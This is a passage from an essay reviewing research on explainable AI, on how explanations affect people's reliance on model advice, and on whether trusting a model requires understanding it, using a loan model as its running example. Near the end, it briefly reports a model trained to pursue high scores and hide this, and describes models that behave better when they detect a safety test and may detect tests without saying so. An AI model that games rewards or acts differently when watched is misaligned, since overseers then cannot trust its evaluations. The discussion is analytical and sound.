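On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model alone 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw the model's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve results in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Explanations written by people did not significantly improve results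 for reviews either, so the quality of the automatic explanations was probably not the main problem.

Experts may not do much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map, but the additional gain from the map was not statistically significant. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on AI and urological images, reports a 2023 finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians became significantly less accurate when they saw predictions from models deliberately biased against, for example, elderly or obese patients.

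In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists overtrusted models. But according to Bansal and colleagues, the participants only rated their own trust, so the result can't show how many wrong predictions they would have accepted.

A more encouraging study, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, included only cases in which the advice was correct, so people who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score.

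### Loan decisions with a chatbot to explain them

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the loan officer's situation. The 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, judged ten loan applications before and after seeing a model's recommendation. The model was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also consult SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations, either on a dashboard or through a chatbot.

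| What people saw with the recommendation | Switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| The same chatbot, also discussing the user's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chatbot based on GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

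All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer. Only the first chatbot made them significantly more likely to abandon a wrong one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group was less accurate than the model alone. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those without explanations. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts most influenced the model's prediction.

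This would have been hard to predict from the questionnaires. People with the dashboard or the simpler chatbots rated the model as more understandable and predictable, but no group rated it as significantly more reliable or said they trusted it more. They still followed its advice more often than the group without explanations.

### Fluent answers, sources and stated doubt

Language models usually supply an explanation without being asked, typically in the form of an argument for the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such arguments affect people. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

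| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy over right and wrong advice. It starts below 50 per cent because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a useful aid should. When an explanation accompanied the sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither.

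The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots in ordinary use sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

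Showing a model's uncertainty has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues mention studies that highlighted doubtful passages in a language model's answers or included phrases expressing doubt, and only some versions helped. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Confidence figures also have to be accurate to be useful, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures before showing them.

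### Results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

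The outcome depended much more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to ignore advice.

Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone.

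This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. The result also doesn't show that people got better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. The gains were largest where the AI performed better than people, and in those cases people benefit from accepting more of its advice whether or not they can judge it.

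If a lender's officers accepted every prediction from a model that is more accurate than they are, average accuracy would rise, but the officers would no longer be a safeguard for any group the model treats badly, such as the self-employed applicants in the earlier example.

### Why explanations make people agree

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people often judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds instead of working through it. People may also believe they understand the model better than they do, an "illusion of explanatory depth" that He and colleagues suspect but didn't test directly. It would explain why the GPT-4 group deferred most to wrong advice while knowing least about what the model relied on.

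Checking also takes effort. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source. According to Raees and Papangelis, people weigh this effort against the benefit of a correct answer. Someone may carefully check an email to their boss but accept a model's label for the mood of a tweet. A loan officer with a long queue and no personal stake in the outcome has little reason to check.

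Information overload, the likely problem with the apartment prices, needs a different remedy. Warning people about an unusual case helped there, and so did having them make their own estimates first. But in the loan experiment, people also decided for themselves first, and explanations still made them give up correct answers.

### When people can check the reasons

Explanations seem to help most when they let people check an answer easily. One of the chatbot's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve questions had such contradictions,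 so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

People also need to know enough to recognise a bad reason. When the model was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent, which didn't happen on the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could answer those book review questions correctly without help, so they may have noticed the model's mistakes and stopped relying on it.

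Some designs try to make people think harder about the advice. Raees and Papangelis report good results from *cognitive forcing*, which makes people engage with a recommendation before accepting it, and from offering a second opinion. He et al. tried something similar with the chatbot that discussed users' own criteria, but it didn't significantly improve users' reliance on its advice.

The value of an explanation to a loan officer therefore depends on what it explains. If a language model reports an applicant's income and cites the line in the bank statement where it found the figure, the officer can check it in seconds. If a model predicts default and attributes eight points of the risk to debt, the officer can confirm the amount of debt but can't quickly tell whether eight points is right. The explanation may still make the prediction more convincing.

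## Is understanding a model necessary for trusting it?

Explanations often fail to help loan officers spot a model's mistakes, but officers might still need to understand a model before they can reasonably trust it. Jacovi and colleagues allow for trust without understanding, since what they call extrinsic trust requires only evidence that a model performs well. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is enough to justify trust. Some also argue that a lender owes applicants reasons for its decisions even if its model is never wrong.

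### Arguments that trust requires understanding

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argues that transparency is necessary for trust. As long as people don't understand how a model reaches its conclusions, how far they can trust it remains an open question. The question becomes more urgent as they rely on models for security, health care and safety.

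Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld that care from asthmatics. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

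*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Behrends, Basl and Grant, 2023) argues that an accurate model can also wrong the people it is used to judge, because decision-makers owe those people "duties of consideration" that automated systems sometimes violate. Some of these duties concern evidence, such as the duties not to ignore relevant evidence and not to use evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. Others concern how the decision-maker acts on the evidence. If a lender can't tell whether its model infers applicants' ethnic group from their other data, it doesn't know whether it is using evidence it shouldn't.

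*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* bases the demand for reasons on people's interest in shaping their own lives. Someone who is refused a loan and doesn't know why can't sensibly choose between paying off debt and waiting for a pay rise. On this view, lenders would owe applicants reasons even if the law didn't already require them to give some.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, replies that explanations good enough for these purposes are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and considers judging them by their outcomes instead. That might protect applicants as a group, but an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused gains little from hearing that most of its decisions are right.

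### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models by comparing them with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still not certain how it works.

Treatments based on plausible theories have harmed people. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because a theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

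London concludes that people should rely on careful testing when they know little about causes, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can lead to patients' deaths. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as an argument from consistency, because London holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

London's answer to the pneumonia case is that the network was right about the risk of death under normal care, but a hospital would be wrong to use it to predict who would die without intensive care. London therefore argues that regulators should allow a model only for the tasks on which it has been shown to work. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice that the two predictions differ, and they could not have learned this from the network's accuracy figure.

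The comparison with medicines also has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep updating models. Regulators demand trials before a drug goes on sale, but few models face anything as strict.

### Trusting a process because it is reliable

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who developed it, illustrated it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

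Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which Humphreys had called essentially opaque because nobody can follow all their steps. In their *computational reliabilism*, scientists can justifiably believe a result without following the steps if the simulation is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

- Verification and validation: tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its results match observations.
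- Robustness: whether models built in different ways give the same result. For example, researchers compared two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- The history of similar methods, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require people to know that a process is reliable. An applicant could then be justified in believing a lender's prediction without having seen any evidence for it, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the lender. Durán and Formanek therefore require scientists to have reasons for relying on a method of verification, but they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

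In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a good record isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish criminals from other people. Given one photo of each kind, it would have rated the criminal's photo as more likely to show a criminal about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photos.

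Durán nevertheless denies that this could justify calling anyone a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either. For Durán, reliability depends on technical performance, links with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public.

This brings back a demand for understanding, but of the subject rather than the computation. A loan model based on income and debt would meet this standard fairly well, because lenders know why both affect repayment. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also calls the reasons that reliability provides "defeasible", meaning that new evidence can overturn them.

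### Whether people face a lower standard

Loan officers are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. The officer may not realise that appearance influenced the decision, and may sincerely give another reason. A review also found that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, even though judges try to be impartial.

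Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people often hold models to an unrealistic standard. People expect a judge to explain a decision by giving reasons, such as which factors counted most, not by describing neural activity. A model's owner should have to provide something similar. How much transparency to require should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a model decides. Zerilli and colleagues would accept a stricter standard for models that could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

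Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. This may explain why the double standard between algorithms and people seems natural.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument, restating it as the premises that opaque models are at least as transparent as people and that, if they are, the demand for more transparent models is mistaken. Even if the first premise is true, the demand isn't obviously mistaken. A lender might find its model's transparency easier to improve than its officers', which would be a good reason to improve it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

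Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that a model, unlike a person, can't lose its job or go to prison for bad decisions. They reply that punishments exist because people have motives to behave badly, which machines lack. A formula that predicts loan default has no motives, but the lender that chose it does. The reply is also less convincing for today's language models, since researchers have trained one to pursue high scores and hide this.

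### Knowing a system as a handler knows a dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that "trust does not demand transparency, and arguably never has". Soldiers can work with combat dogs whose minds they can't see because they have trained with the dogs and can sense when they are likely to misbehave. Wood wants people to become "handlers" of AI systems in the same way, taking part in a system's training, trying to trick it, and learning what kinds of mistakes it makes. They would also be responsible for what it did.

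Familiarity can be a source of knowledge. An officer who has seen a model fail on dozens of self-employed applicants has learned something useful without examining its weights. But familiarity can also lead people to trust a system more than its quality warrants. Wood says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes that the owners aren't always as good at predicting what the animals will do. Soldiers have grown attached even to simple bomb-disposal robots, and one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

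Wood writes mainly about trained professionals in the armed forces, and Wood's approach offers little to a loan applicant, who deals with the lender's model only once. Handlers also have to get to know the system again after a major update. Wood accepts that even people who know a system well can't be sure how it will behave in an unfamiliar environment.

### A loan model in a recession

An unfamiliar environment is a problem for everyone who relies on a record of success. Statisticians speak of *distribution shift* when a model meets data that differ systematically from the data it learned from. In lending, this can happen in two ways:

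- The applicants change. More people with low incomes or high debts apply, so the model has to judge cases of which it has seen few examples.
- The relationship changes. People with the same income, debt and postcode as before become more likely to default, for instance because more of them lose their jobs.

Suppose the loan model was trained on data from ten good years, and a recession then adds 0.7 (an invented figure) to everyone's true *z*. For an applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 at the lower-risk address, the model still computes *z* = −1.9 and predicts a 13 per cent risk of default. The true *z* is now −1.2, a risk of about 23 per cent. The lender therefore approves an applicant whose true risk exceeds its 20 per cent limit. To keep true risk below that limit, it would have to refuse everyone whose predicted risk is above about 11 per cent.

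More testing on old loans would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 past borrowers who scored 13 per cent, the lender could estimate their default rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, but only for the good years. It takes months or years to learn which new borrowers default.

Understanding the model would help here, because anyone who reads the formula can see that it has no input for the state of the economy and so can't respond to a recession. They still wouldn't know how much to correct it. Someone who knew only that all the data came from good years would have the same warning. Transparency about data can therefore provide some of what people expect from explanations. The lender could also test the model on loans from an earlier recession, if it has kept the records.

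Distribution shift can occur between places as well as over time. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology as a way to improve decisions about cancer treatment. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The doctors may not always have been right, but the system's record in the United States was clearly a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

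### What outside tests can measure

Outsiders can still learn a lot about a model they don't understand. For example, they can measure how often a language model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Suppose two models each fail to answer 300 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60 per cent of these, giving 180 wrong answers, and the second guesses on 5 per cent, giving 15. Both decline to answer the rest.

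A user who can't check facts has good reason to care about this difference, which can be found without looking inside either model. But a guessing rate doesn't show how much a model knows, because it leaves out the questions the model got right.

Tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects them. Suppose a developer's new model attacks other people's computers less often in a safety test than the old one did, but its output states more often that it is being tested. The improvement may also hold outside tests, or it may occur only when the model detects one.

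The old model might attack in 20 of 100 runs and never mention a test. The new one might attack in only 10 of 100, but write in 50 others that it is being tested. In the 50 runs without such a statement, it attacks 10 times, the same 20 per cent rate as the old model. Counting these statements doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic's safety tests of Claude suggest that models can also detect a test without writing that they have.

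Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for trusting a language model than for trusting a loan formula, because a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, while the formula gives the same answer either way. Tools that examine a model's internal activity can provide some of the missing evidence, even if they explain only a small part of what the model does.

### Trusting the institution behind the model

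People often rely on things they neither understand nor test. Most bank customers have never examined their bank's accounts, but they know that regulators supervise the bank and that deposit insurance covers their savings. Von Eschenbach considers transparency necessary for trust, but he thinks it is more promising to make the whole "socio-technical system" trustworthy, which includes the people, organisations and rules around a model as well as the technology. Knowles and Richards similarly argue that public trust in AI depends on rules that people can see being enforced.

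Whether this trust is reasonable depends partly on incentives. A lender has a strong motive to check its model's predictions for the people it approves, because their defaults cost it money. It has a weaker motive to look for wrongful refusals, because it never sees what they cost. Liability can correct this only if someone can detect and prove the mistake, which is hard for an applicant who sees only one decision.

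Institutions can also fail at the technical work that people trust them to do. Durán describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. The patients had no way of knowing that the software had been inadequately tested, that its error messages were cryptic, that the operators lacked the training to interpret them, or that the machine had no independent safety mechanism to catch software errors.

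Zerilli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of audit that could better justify trust. An accreditation audit checks in advance whether a system has the right qualifications, much as a professional needs a degree. Accreditation alone would not protect a lender's customers in a recession. A performance audit keeps checking how well the system performs, and Zerilli and colleagues recommend it for sensitive decisions such as parole and medical screening. Auditors need their own evidence in either case, so trusting an institution means leaving the necessary testing or understanding to people who are better equipped for it.

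### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides appeal to high stakes. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain them. London points out that patients also suffer when doctors use a less accurate model. The answer depends on whether tests can rule out the failures that matter. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses without one; for less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million. A lender can learn from ordinary defaults because they are frequent and it can survive them. Nobody can build up such a record for a rare disaster, so it helps more there to understand the model or to have a person who can stop it in time. In Wood and Rebera's example, a system wrongly identifies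 an unarmed person as a threat. The mistake may be harmless if an officer reviews the video before anyone acts, but fatal if the system controls a weapon.

The sides also have different conditions in mind. London's examples come from medicine, where a drug that worked last year will probably work next year. Credit markets and language models change faster, so evidence about them goes out of date sooner. A lender can reasonably rely on an opaque model's record while conditions are stable, provided it monitors the results and knows which conditions the record covers.

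Testing can't settle whether lenders owe applicants reasons for their own sake. As a compromise, Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people mainly need to know why a decision is correct, rather than how the model works. They call this "algorithmic justifiability". A lender could tell a refused applicant that 21 per cent of past borrowers with the same income, debt and postcode defaulted, which supports the prediction without describing the model. But the applicant can still object to being judged by their neighbours' defaults, and evidence that the prediction is accurate doesn't answer that objection.
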